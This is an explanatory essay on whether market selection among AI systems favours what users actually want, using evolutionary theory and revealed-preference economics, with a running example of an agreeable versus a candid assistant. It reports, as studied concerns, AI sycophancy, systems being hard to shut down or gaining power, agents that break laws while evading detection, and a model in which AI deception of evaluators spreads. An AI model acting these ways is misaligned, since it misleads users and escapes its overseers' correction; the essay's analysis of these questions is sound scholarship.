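# Revealed, informed and reflective preference as standards for judging AI adoption

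## What does it mean to say that selection favours an AI people choose?

Adoption is the choice by a person, firm or public body to start or keep using an AI system. These choices influence which systems are built next, because developers build more of what people adopt. Several writers on AI risk describe this as a form of natural selection, and some argue that it can favour AI that people do not want. Whether that contradicts the fact that people chose the AI depends on what "want" means.

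Suppose two chat assistants cost the same. When shown a weak business plan, the candid one points out the flaw and the agreeable one calls the plan promising. Over a year, the agreeable assistant takes users from the candid one, whose maker retrains it to be more agreeable. One observer reports that people chose the agreeable assistant, and another reports that the fitter assistant spread. Does the second report add anything to the first?

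To say that selection favours the more agreeable assistant is to predict that next year's assistants will be more agreeable on average, which "people chose it" does not imply. Selection needs three conditions, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 without tying them to genes. Individuals differ (variation), some kinds leave more successors than others (differential success), and successors resemble what they came from (inheritance). The assistants meet all three. They differ in agreeableness, the more agreeable one gains users faster, and next year's models resemble this year's winner because its developer builds on it or a rival imitates it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evolution in AI: Darwinian, which is selection among existing variants; Lamarckian, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier models learned; and agent-directed,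 in which AI agents themselves control where the effort of searching for improvements goes. The prediction is the same whichever kind is at work.

The second observer claims that AI systems with some trait spread because of that trait and displace systems without it. This can be called a selection claim.

### Is "survival of the fittest" empty?

The claim that selection favours "fitter" assistants is a tautology if "fitter" just means "gained more users". Critics have made the same objection to "survival of the fittest", the slogan Herbert Spencer coined in the 1860s, though Evolving Thoughts' *The tautology problem* (2009) traces the objection only to about 1958, the centenary of Darwin's theory. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring, the slogan means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. No observation could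 count against that, and it explains nothing. Biologists have often invited the objection by how they define fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 called the fittest individuals those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

Most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, but its fragility is still real. It rests on the structure of the glass and helps explain why the glass breaks if someone drops it. Similarly, on a definition from the late 1970s, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. The fitter organism may be unlucky and leave none, so "the fitter one spread" can be false in a particular case.

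The definition needed repair almost immediately. Suppose one line of organisms has two offspring every year, and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but after ten years the steady line has grown 1,024-fold and the fluctuating one 243-fold (the encyclopedia gives 512 for the steady line, one doubling short). So a disposition to leave more offspring on average is not quite what the definition needs, and philosophers still disagree about whether a single formula can cover every such case.

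Adoption figures alone also cannot show which assistant selection favours. Suppose the agreeable assistant has been winning new users from the candid one by seven to three, and this quarter they split evenly. The agreeable assistant may have a real advantage and this quarter was a fluke, or the earlier quarters may have been the fluke. Older sales figures do not settle the question, since they could be flukes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this regress for biological populations and escapes it by relying on knowledge of the traits, and how they suit the environment, that does not come from counting descendants. For assistants, someone could give both a hundred flawed business plans before launch, count how often each praises the plan, and predict that the one with the higher count will gain users. Because that prediction could fail, the selection claim is not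 a tautology.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a version of Waddington's definition for AI, in which a system's fitness is the degree to which it propagates. On that definition alone, "the fittest AI spreads" is true by stipulation. But Hendrycks also names traits that he expects to help an AI spread, before seeing which systems do. These include being useful, merely appearing useful, being hard to shut down and gaining power. Under appearing useful he describes sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear instead of what serves them in the long run. His expectation that sycophancy, the agreeable assistant's trait, helps an AI spread is a guess that evidence could overturn.

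### Breeders, markets and ecosystems

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, makes a much larger forecast, that competition will select for selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not anything in the system intends it. He argues that firms and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught, so the laxer agent will sometimes do better and give its owner an advantage. Rivals must then copy it or fall behind, so law-breaking agents can spread even if nobody wants them.

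As historical evidence, he cites the field's move from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems that perform better but that their makers understand less. This is decent evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but it doesn't yet show that selfishness spreads.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's forecast follows. They argue that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, whereas people guide the selection of AI, much as they do in domestication. Breeders control which dogs reproduce and rarely breed from a dog that attacks people, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Humans likewise decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, "based on selection criteria desirable to them".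 A competitive market does not have to undermine this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Boudry and Friederich do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", since an army that selects the deadliest AI it can get has domesticated that AI too. They also share Hendrycks's fears about what would happen if AI systems "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision.

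In the abstract of their April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reprinted by The Living Library, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans impose the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. This is close to the distinction between domestic and feral, and they dispute which side AI is on. They point out that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all shape what succeeds. Selection also continues after release. A firm may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and an adversary for offensive capability. The comparison with livestock is also weak in one respect. According to a figure caption from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological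 Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers bred for traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may affect theirs.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection is still breeding when many people do it. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making separate, often unconscious decisions, without a central designer. When people select by many different criteria, the results are also less likely to converge on one nasty type. He compares AI that hooks its users to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be appealing and addictive, and whose harm came from a human wish for profit. In his view, calling such a product selfish is as redundant as saying that poodle genes manipulate people's fondness for fluff.

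The exchange continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can go wrong, because evaluators of a complex AI can examine only its behaviour (its "phenotype") and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepted this in *What Does AI Want?* but was not alarmed, since breeders selected on outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. His concession matters more for everyday adoption than for the catastrophes both sides were discussing, because users also select on what they can observe. They notice an answer's warm tone at once, but find out only later, if at all, whether a business plan was any good.

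### Desirable to whom, and when?

Boudry is right about the word "selfish", at least in simple cases. If users like praise, that explains why an agreeable assistant spreads, and referring to the assistant's interests adds nothing. (The biologists' question of who controls whom when people breed sugar beet for sweetness is harder to dismiss.) Users' liking for praise shows who did the selecting, but not whether they got what they wanted. The phrase "desirable to them" obscures the difference between what people select and what they want.

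Whether a cigarette counts as desirable depends on who is judging it and by what standard. Its addictiveness was desirable to the company. The cigarette was desirable to the smoker who bought it, if buying it is proof enough. But sales don't show whether it is desirable to a smoker who has read the mortality figures, or to one who has tried four times to quit. Boudry counts cigarettes as a social harm, so he must be using some standard other than purchase.

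Boudry and Friederich also write that firms win markets by being better at satisfying consumer demand "or just manipulating consumers into buying", and either way the firm makes the sale. They allow that customs people copy without much reflection, such as addictions, superstitions and fads, can subvert human interests. Boudry's reply treats sycophancy as a product of domestication, in which companies, regulators and consumers press for obedient and helpful AI until it becomes "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". This fits the case in dispute, where people select for a trait and then find it annoying.

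Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without intending to. Most adoption of AI is surely unconscious in this sense. Someone who prefers the kinder answer on a bad evening isn't trying to shape the next generation of assistants.

Sometimes the adopter has hardly any choice. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome spread because it had features people wanted, such as tabs and pop-up blocking. Internet Explorer had a different advantage for a time, because some websites required it and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. A count of installed browsers would have shown both as successful, without distinguishing the one people liked from the one they were stuck with.

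*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models the same difficulty formally. It describes each AI program by a pair (c, d), where c is the underlying system, including its genuine capability, and d is its strategy for deceiving evaluators. Fitness is the sum f(c) + g(d), and the model assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is neither better nor worse at designing a capable successor. Selection then increases both capability and deception. Suppose the evaluators are users. To use invented numbers, a candid assistant might score 5 for usefulness and 0 for flattery, while an agreeable one scores 4 and 2. The agreeable assistant spreads because its total is 6 rather than 5, even though it is less useful. Real markets may not be additive, and the model does not specify how large the flattery term is in any of them. But if both terms exist,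 adoption figures alone cannot separate them, because growth reflects only the total.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The phrase "desirable to humans" needs measurable thresholds too.

### Four standards and a dilemma

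A standard of preference is a rule for deciding what a chooser counts as wanting. Four such standards are common in economics and philosophy. Revealed preference is what we infer a person prefers from what they actually choose. Informed preference is what the person would choose if they knew certain specified facts, such as how often each assistant praises plans that later fail. Reflective endorsement is the person's approval of a choice after a chance to think it over. Idealised preference is what the person would want, or would want for themselves, if they were fully informed and rational.

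The gap between adoption and endorsement is the difference between what spreads and what choosers would approve of under a given standard. In the simplest case, it is A − E, where A is the share of users who adopt the agreeable assistant and E is the share who would approve of it under that standard. Suppose that 70 users in 100 adopt it. If only 45 would still pick it after seeing how often it praised bad plans, the gap by informed preference is 25 points. If 60 of the 100 approve of it after a month's thought, the gap by reflective endorsement is 10 points. Both figures can be correct because they use different standards, so anyone who claims that unwanted AI is spreading should say which standard they mean.

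If actual choice is the standard, E equals A by definition, so the gap is zero whatever anyone later finds out about the assistant or about its users' regrets. "People are adopting AI that they do not want" becomes a contradiction. Treating fitness as a disposition does not remove that contradiction, although it does preserve the claim that the assistant spread because it was agreeable, which a test of the trait before launch can still support or undermine.

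A standard far from actual choice, such as what perfectly rational people would want, does not by itself determine E, because nobody can observe what such people would want. A critic of flattery can claim that none of them would choose the agreeable assistant, which makes the gap 70 points. An admirer can claim that all of them would, which makes the gap minus 30 points and means that the assistant has not spread far enough. No survey or experiment could refute either claim, so the size of the gap depends only on what the critic or the admirer already thought of flattery.

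## What can be learned from choices alone?

A standard based only on what people choose still has some testable content, because a person's purchases can conflict with each other. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. He wanted to study consumer demand without mentioning utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure, so he used only prices and purchases, which an outsider can observe.

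If someone buys one bundle of goods when a different bundle would have cost no more, economists call the first bundle "revealed preferred" to the second, since the buyer could have chosen the second instead. If the second would have cost less, the first is strictly revealed preferred. Samuelson's rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that two different bundles cannot each be revealed preferred to the other.

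Suppose the candid and the agreeable assistant both charge by the hour. In May the candid one costs $1 and the agreeable one $2, and a user spends $10 on 2 hours of the first and 4 of the second, the bundle (2, 4). In June the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on the bundle (4, 2). These purchases break the rule, because in each month she could have bought the other month's bundle for $8 and spent the remaining $2 on extra hours. If she always prefers more hours to fewer, no fixed ranking of bundles fits both purchases. Her tastes may have changed between May and June, but we cannot tell from the purchases alone whether they did or whether her choices were inconsistent.

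A conflict can also involve three or more purchases. Suppose that every month a user buys one hour each of two assistants, chosen from A, B and C.

| Month | Prices of A, B, C | Cost of A and B | Cost of B and C | Cost of A and C | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1, $2, $3 | $3 | $5 | $4 | A and C |
| 2 | $3, $1, $2 | $4 | $3 | $5 | A and B |
| 3 | $2, $3, $1 | $5 | $4 | $3 | B and C |

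No two of these months break the weak axiom, but together the choices form a cycle. The user chose A and C over A and B, then A and B over B and C, then B and C over A and C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out cycles of any length that have at least one strict step.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this axiom captures everything that the usual theory of the consumer implies about a finite list of purchases. If the list satisfies the axiom, some well-behaved utility function (continuous, concave and increasing in every good) fits it, and if the list violates the axiom, none does. The test is a simple calculation. For each purchase t, one looks for a utility number u_t and a positive number λ_t, roughly the value of an extra dollar at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

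u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices).

For the user who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2), both cost differences are −2, so the numbers would have to satisfy u_June ≤ u_May − 2λ_May and u_May ≤ u_June − 2λ_June. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_May + λ_June), which is impossible when both λs are positive. This test depends on the assumption that people want more rather than less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without it every list of purchases would pass, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything.

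The theory is therefore testable, but it tests only consistency. A user who spends her whole $10 on the agreeable assistant every month, whatever the prices, gets 5 hours in May and 10 in June and passes. She would still pass if its praise had ruined her business. Passing also doesn't show that she has any aim, since someone who picks by running down a checklist satisfies the weak axiom too, as Bernheim (2008) notes in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*.

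### Is a preference anything more than a choice?

Using Afriat's theorem doesn't require believing that preferences *are* choices. Some economists do believe this, at least about "preference" as economics uses the word.

In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer bluntly defended relying on choices alone. They argued that when a theory draws on psychological evidence, economists can test any new choices it predicts, and if it predicts none, the psychology adds nothing to economics. This argument is good for forecasting which assistant will gain users, but much weaker for finding out whether users got what they wanted, because two accounts of a user's wants could predict all the same purchases and still differ on whether she got what she wanted.

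Amartya Sen complained in 1977 that economists use "preference" both for what a person chooses and for what makes that person better off. The two differ when people act on a commitment, as when an illustrator refuses to use an image generator out of loyalty to her colleagues, knowing that it would make her life easier. In an example from Bernheim, a man splits a prize equally with his partner to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else imposed a split that gave him everything, but his further choices can't settle whether he would be, because if he were offered that split, he would feel guilty about taking it.

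Bernheim concludes that economists should judge welfare directly by choice, because he thinks that attempts to measure well-being also face serious difficulties. He offers three possible reasons for deferring to choice: that it is a good proxy for well-being, that a general policy of deference leads to better government, or that choice deserves respect in itself. Only the first reason would make the spread of an AI system evidence that it is good for its users.

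The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she eats next. Similarly, two people with opposite preferences may both use the agreeable assistant, one because she likes it better and the other because he wrongly thinks that the candid one has shut down.

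Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts part of this. She argues that economists must describe the options as the chooser believes them to be, but can still treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice among options described that way. On this view, Sam chose what she took to be avocado. Thoma would include a feature in an option's description whenever the chooser's belief about whether the option has it would change the choice. Beck replies that these are exactly the features that the person's preferences respond to, so Thoma is using information about preferences without calling it that.

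Whoever is right about that, Thoma's concession matters for AI. On her terms, a user who takes an agreeable assistant's praise for an honest assessment has chosen an honest assessment, so we need not conclude that the user prefers flattery. Adoption figures record which product people used but not what they took it to be, so even a firm defender of revealed preference needs more evidence to say what users prefer.

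Treating preference as choice also weakens explanations. If "users preferred the agreeable assistant" only means that they chose it, the statement cannot explain why they chose it, just as "the fittest spread" explains nothing if fitness means spreading. But the behavioural reading has the advantage of generality, which Thoma stresses. It applies readily to a firm or a ministry, which can choose an AI system consistently without having a mind.

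### How much would people accept to give up AI?

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales reveal little about how much they value them. Economists have instead tried to measure people's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give something up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American adults who use generative AI, 1,491 of them in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each respondent said whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a single sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers then estimated a demand curve from the share who accepted each sum.

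The average valuation rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by 115 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus, the benefit to users beyond what they pay, of about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned about $14 billion in consumer revenue from these products worldwide in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, which put the American surplus at $97 billion in 2024. The latest estimate, in Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The increase from $172 billion came from new users, since individual valuations fell slightly after March.

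The typical user is much less attached to AI than the average suggests. In March 2026 the median was only $11.48, so half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for that amount or less. (The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.) But 12% refused even $500. The method counts each of them at $500, the most it allows, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half of the estimated surplus. A higher cap would have made the estimate larger.

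These answers are hypothetical, not revealed preferences in the strict sense, because nobody gave anything up or received any money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical answers may be biased and list a check against real choices as future work. Such checks are possible. For example, Brynjolfsson (2025) reports a median valuation of $37.76 a month for Facebook from a study that gave participants an incentive to answer honestly.

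*PRISM-X* (2026) describes a design for studying AI in which participants' choices have real stakes. Participants talk to four assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The experimenters then pick one assistant at random. If a participant's bid is at least the cost of providing that assistant, she gets the subscription at cost. Otherwise there is no sale. Because her bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays, she does best by bidding what the subscription is worth to her. For example, if it is worth £5 to her and costs £4, a bid of £3 means she misses the chance to buy it for £1 less than it is worth to her. If it costs £6, a bid of £7 means she pays £1 more than it is worth to her.

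Separate bids are also closer to the evidence needed for a selection claim. The American surveys asked about all AI tools at once and found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They are decent evidence that many people would rather keep chatbots than lose them, but they don't show whether people want agreeable ones. If two assistants differed only in agreeableness, the difference between a person's bids for them would measure the monetary value that person places on the trait.

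Even a real bid would not show that a product is good for the bidder. A smoker might demand a large sum to go without cigarettes for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimates leave out harms such as "digital addiction" and loss of expertise. People may also value AI highly because they are mistaken about what it does for them, or because they feel pressure to compete with others who use it.

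### AI that comes with something else

Much AI comes bundled with products people already use. Suppose an office suite costs $30 a month and is sold only with a built-in assistant, and a firm values the suite without the assistant at $40 a month. If the firm buys the suite, the purchase shows only that the assistant doesn't reduce the suite's value to the firm by more than $10 a month. The firm might be willing to pay $5 a month to remove the assistant and still be counted as an adopter. To learn more about the assistant's value, the seller would have to offer the suite with and without it and vary the difference in price.

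A default has a similar effect. Suppose the assistant is on by default, and a user would pay $2 to avoid the effort of switching it off. If she leaves it on, her choice shows only that v is at least −2, even if the default hasn't influenced what she thinks of the assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that their estimate of AI's value may be too low because respondents overlook the AI embedded in search results and customer service. Counting that AI would raise the estimate if people like it, but lower it if they would rather have a human agent or a plain list of links. The survey cannot distinguish these cases.

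People who use AI at work may not have chosen it themselves. In the March 2026 survey, 49% of respondents used generative AI for their jobs, and the median valuation was about $9 higher for those who did, other things being equal. AI may make their work easier, but some may also have thought about what their manager would say if they stopped using it for a month. The questionnaire didn't cover whether people had to use AI at work, and its category of paid subscribers included people whose employers paid.

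Timur Kuran's *Private and Public Preferences* points out that someone who joins a riot against the government reveals that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government. He may just think it dangerous to stay out. Likewise, an employee who uses the assistant under orders reveals that she prefers using it to disobeying. Her employer decided to adopt it, so the adoption is evidence of what the employer wants. To find out what she wants, the employer could let staff switch the assistant off without penalty and see who does.

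## What if people choose differently in different circumstances?

Even staff who are free to switch an assistant off may not make the same choice every time. Someone might keep it on while struggling with a report, then switch it off when planning the next day's work.

People's choices can also depend on how the options are described. *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) illustrates this with a 1981 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same result, only 22% of a second group chose it.

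Economists call a feature of the situation a frame if it affects the choice but not what is on offer. The order of a list, the default and the moment of choosing can all be frames. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a standard that often makes it unnecessary to decide which choices should count when they conflict across frames.

### Ranking only where choices agree

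In their framework, a choice situation is a pair (X, f), where X is a set of options and f is a frame. Whoever applies the standard must first decide which choice situations count as evidence. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in those situations when x is available. She doesn't have to choose x every time, since she may like a third option better than both.

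In a hypothetical example, a user can choose the agreeable assistant, the candid one or no assistant, and she makes that choice either when she wants an answer or a day ahead.

| Options | Choice in the moment | Choice a day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, candid, none | Agreeable | Candid |
| Agreeable, candid | Agreeable | Candid |
| Agreeable, none | Agreeable | Agreeable |
| Candid, none | Candid | Candid |

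She never goes without an assistant when she could have one, so both assistants rank above having none. But neither assistant ranks above the other, because her choice between them depends on the frame. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent user would switch for a small discount, whereas she may feel strongly about each choice when she makes it.

The ranking can't contain a cycle, however erratic her choices are. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that she is offered all three. She can't choose y because x is available, or z because y is available, or x because z is available, so she has nothing left to choose. But the proof assumes that she always chooses something (possibly "none") and that every finite set of options appears in at least one situation that counts. Under these assumptions, every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option on it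 beats.

The standard also never overrules a choice that counts. If the user picks the agreeable assistant from a menu, nothing else on that menu can be unambiguously chosen over it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs. A rule that ranked x above y where P* did not would overrule at least one choice of y made when x was available.

This makes it hard to show from choices alone that unwanted AI is spreading. If in-the-moment choices count, nobody who picked the agreeable assistant over the candid one would clearly have been better off with the candid one. Bernheim and Rangel prove a similar result for whole markets. If every choice counts and firms maximise profit, there is no feasible alternative that every consumer would unambiguously choose over a competitive equilibrium. A critic of such a market has to find an ordinary market failure, such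 as pollution, or give a reason for setting some choices aside.

### How much is the assistant worth?

Conflicting choices also put bounds on how much money something is worth to a person. Suppose the user would pay up to $12 a month for the agreeable assistant when choosing in the moment, but only $5 a month when choosing a day ahead. Its monthly value to her is then between $5 and $12. She clearly gains if she buys it for $4 and clearly loses at $15. At $8, she gains $4 based on her choice in the moment but loses $3 based on her choice a day ahead, so the standard can't be used to determine whether she is better off.

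Suppose she would also pay $7 for the candid assistant in the moment and $9 a day ahead. If the two assistants differ only in agreeableness, that trait is worth $5 to her in the moment and minus $4 a day ahead. An experimenter who collected her bids at only one of these times would get a precise figure but could easily get the sign wrong for the other time.

Each new frame can widen the range but never narrow it. If she would pay $20 for the agreeable assistant late at night after a bad day, the range becomes $5 to $20. When frames barely affect choices, the range is narrow, and Bernheim and Rangel show that their standard approaches ordinary revealed preference.

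### Is flattery a frame?

It isn't obvious whether an assistant's flattery distorts the user's choice or is part of what she is choosing. To test this, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses for her. If the planner has to give her a red car or a green car, the colour means the same as it would if she chose, so it is a feature of the car. But the moment at which *she* chooses drops out when the planner takes over, so it belongs to the frame.

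By this test, praise in the assistant's answers is a feature of the product, because the user would still get it if her employer had picked the assistant, while a flattering message on the sign-up page is a frame. So a critic can't dismiss people's choice of the agreeable assistant just by calling its flattery a frame. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line between features and frames elsewhere. Their method works wherever the line is drawn, but analysts who draw it differently may reach different conclusions.

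### When can a choice be set aside?

Bernheim and Rangel allow refinement, their term for removing some choice situations from the evidence. Fewer situations mean fewer conflicts, so the standard may rank more pairs. Their main ground for removing a situation is independent evidence that the chooser misunderstood the options.

Bernheim later illustrated this with a woman choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, so she picks it. Her choice is a mistake only if she misunderstood her options, which she did, and also prefers the red box when she understands them. If she likes pears better than apples, the yellow box was the right choice despite her misunderstanding.

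The second condition is important for AI because nearly every user misunderstands something about how a language model works, so a critic applying only the first condition could set aside almost any choice. Suppose a user thinks the agreeable assistant would praise two out of ten flawed business plans, and tests show that it praises nine. If she still picks it after learning the true figure, her misunderstanding is not a reason to call her original choice a mistake.

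Bernheim accepts several kinds of evidence that people misunderstood a choice. Researchers can ask them factual questions with checkable answers, or use eye-tracking to see whether they looked at every option. What people say afterwards can also help if it identifies a false belief, as in "I thought there were bananas in this box". "I wish I had picked the other box" is not good evidence, because the speaker may now see things differently, and treating her regret as decisive would favour her later view over her earlier one without a reason.

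A judge who values honest criticism over encouragement may dislike a user's preference for encouragement, but that doesn't show that the user misunderstood anything. Many economists treat choices people make in advance as their true preferences and in-the-moment choices as lapses of self-control. Bernheim objects that one could just as well say that people over-intellectualise when they plan ahead and appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. The same problem arises in deciding whether users' on-the-spot ratings of AI answers reflect their true preferences.

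Bernheim and Rangel think we can't settle which of the user's two choices should count by asking her, because her answer would be another choice, made in a frame of its own. If she answers a day ahead, her answer is hardly a neutral judgment of whether day-ahead choices are better. Reflective endorsement also faces this difficulty, since people have to reflect at some particular time.

An experiment that Bernheim ran with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi shows how refinement works in practice. Participants valued pairs of investments that were worth the same, such as $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and $24 paid in 15 days, which are equal apart from rounding. A person who would pay different amounts for the two is responding to the description. That doesn't show which valuation is wrong, or that either is. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers have a reason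 to set aside his valuation of the first investment and keep his valuation of the second.

They used this method to evaluate a lesson in financial education. People understood compound interest better after the lesson and reported using what they had learned. Yet their decisions did not improve overall, because only the lesson's motivational rhetoric changed their behaviour. Tests of knowledge alone would have made the lesson look like a success.

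### Does the standard rank too little?

One objection is that a standard is of little use if it cannot rank the agreeable and candid assistants. Bernheim replies that the ambiguity reflects the limits of our knowledge, and that anyone who wants a more definite answer should look for evidence of misunderstanding. He adds that conflicting choices sometimes matter less than expected.

His example is a study of American workplace pensions he did with Fradkin and Popov. Many employees keep the default contribution rate, as if changing it were extremely costly. In other frames, such as committing to a rate a day in advance, the apparent cost could be very small. The choice of frame made surprisingly little difference to conclusions about the best default, because only employees who change the rate incur the cost, and they tend to be those for whom it appears low anyway.

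This reply is good for pensions but weaker for the two assistants, because the frames reverse the ranking of the assistants we want to compare. The ambiguity therefore affects the whole question.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for a "model-based" alternative, in which economists rely on a theory of how people choose. Suppose a user picks an agreeable assistant from a list of ten with a candid one at the bottom, but picks the candid one when offered only those two. P* does not rank one above the other. If the right theory is that she reads only the top of a long list, we can infer that she prefers the candid one.

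Bernheim thinks economists can often get this benefit without the full theory. If eye-tracking shows that the user never reached the end of the long list, economists can set that choice aside and keep the choice from the pair. He also points out that a theory can predict choices perfectly without showing what makes people better off. Suppose every option has two scores, and people choose the option with the highest first score among those whose second score is high enough. One economist says the first score measures how noticeable an option is and the second how good it is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Another swaps the labels and says people take the best option they notice. The two economists predict the same choices but disagree about which options are good for people.

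I find this objection convincing where nobody has evidence about what the scores represent.

 Where such evidence exists, as it might from eye-tracking, the model-based approach has more to offer.

### Does judgement come back in?

Another complaint is that refining preferences reintroduces the judge's values. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev define a frame as something that influences a choice although the theorist considers it irrelevant. In their example, a politician's supporters artificially increase his visibility on social media, which sways a voter who doesn't know about the manipulation. The theorist decides that visibility should not matter to the voter and that manipulation should.

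They also show that two attractive principles conflict when choices depend on the frame. The first is that whatever a person chooses in a frame is best for her in that frame. The second is that what is best for her doesn't change with the frame. Both can't hold for the user with two assistants, because she reverses her choice overnight. Bernheim and Rangel keep the second principle without calling either choice wrong, but only by giving up a complete ranking. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) propose a weaker form of the first principle that allows for people's errors. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object more broadly to reconstructing the preferences people would have without their errors. Thoma (2021), however, defends Bernheim and Rangel's framework against Sugden's criticism.

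Bernheim's requirement of evidence limits the judge's discretion, and he has applied it to other behavioural economists' work. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. They treated the choices made with those tags as correct. Bernheim objects that they had not shown that shoppers misunderstood anything. The researchers' own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax, and the new tags may simply have drawn attention to different aspects of the purchase.

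Deciding which choices to set aside still takes some judgement, but other people can see and test it. In the constructed example, the candid assistant ranks first if the in-the-moment choices are set aside, and the agreeable one ranks first if the day-ahead choices are. A critic who reports only the first result can expect someone to ask what the user misunderstood in the moment.

### Learning from people who ignore the default

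To apply Bernheim and Rangel's standard, we need to know what the same person would choose in different frames, but adoption data usually show each person in only one. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) offers a way to deal with this limitation for choices between two options.

Goldin and Reck give the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. Goldin and Reck assume that the two groups are comparable, as they would be if the company assigned customers at random, and that no one rejects an option because it is the default. The 40% who opted in went against the default, so 40% of all customers would give permission under either policy. Likewise, the 35% who opted out went against the default, so 35% would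 refuse under either policy. The other 25% go along with the default.

Goldin and Reck also assume that people who choose the same way in both frames are choosing what they prefer. So of the 75% of customers who choose consistently, about 53% (40 out of 75) prefer to give permission. This can be calculated even though each customer chose only once. The preferences of the remaining 25% are unknown, so the share of all customers who prefer to give permission could be anything from 40% to 65%.

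To narrow that range, researchers need to know how people who follow the default differ from those who don't. They can adjust for characteristics such as age, or vary something, such as time pressure, that makes people more likely to follow the default without changing what they prefer. Assuming that the two groups are alike would be risky. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that most of the consistent employees preferred to enrol, but that employees' preferences were strongly related to how much the default affected them.

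The same method could put bounds on the gap between adoption and endorsement. Suppose a company makes an agreeable assistant the default for a random half of new users and a candid one the default for the rest, and lets everyone switch. If 70% of the first group keep the agreeable setting and 30% of the second group switch to it, then 30% choose agreeable either way, 30% choose candid either way and 40% follow the default. If the company then makes agreeable the default for everyone, 70% will adopt it, but the share who prefer it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. By this standard, the gap is therefore between 0 and 40 percentage points.

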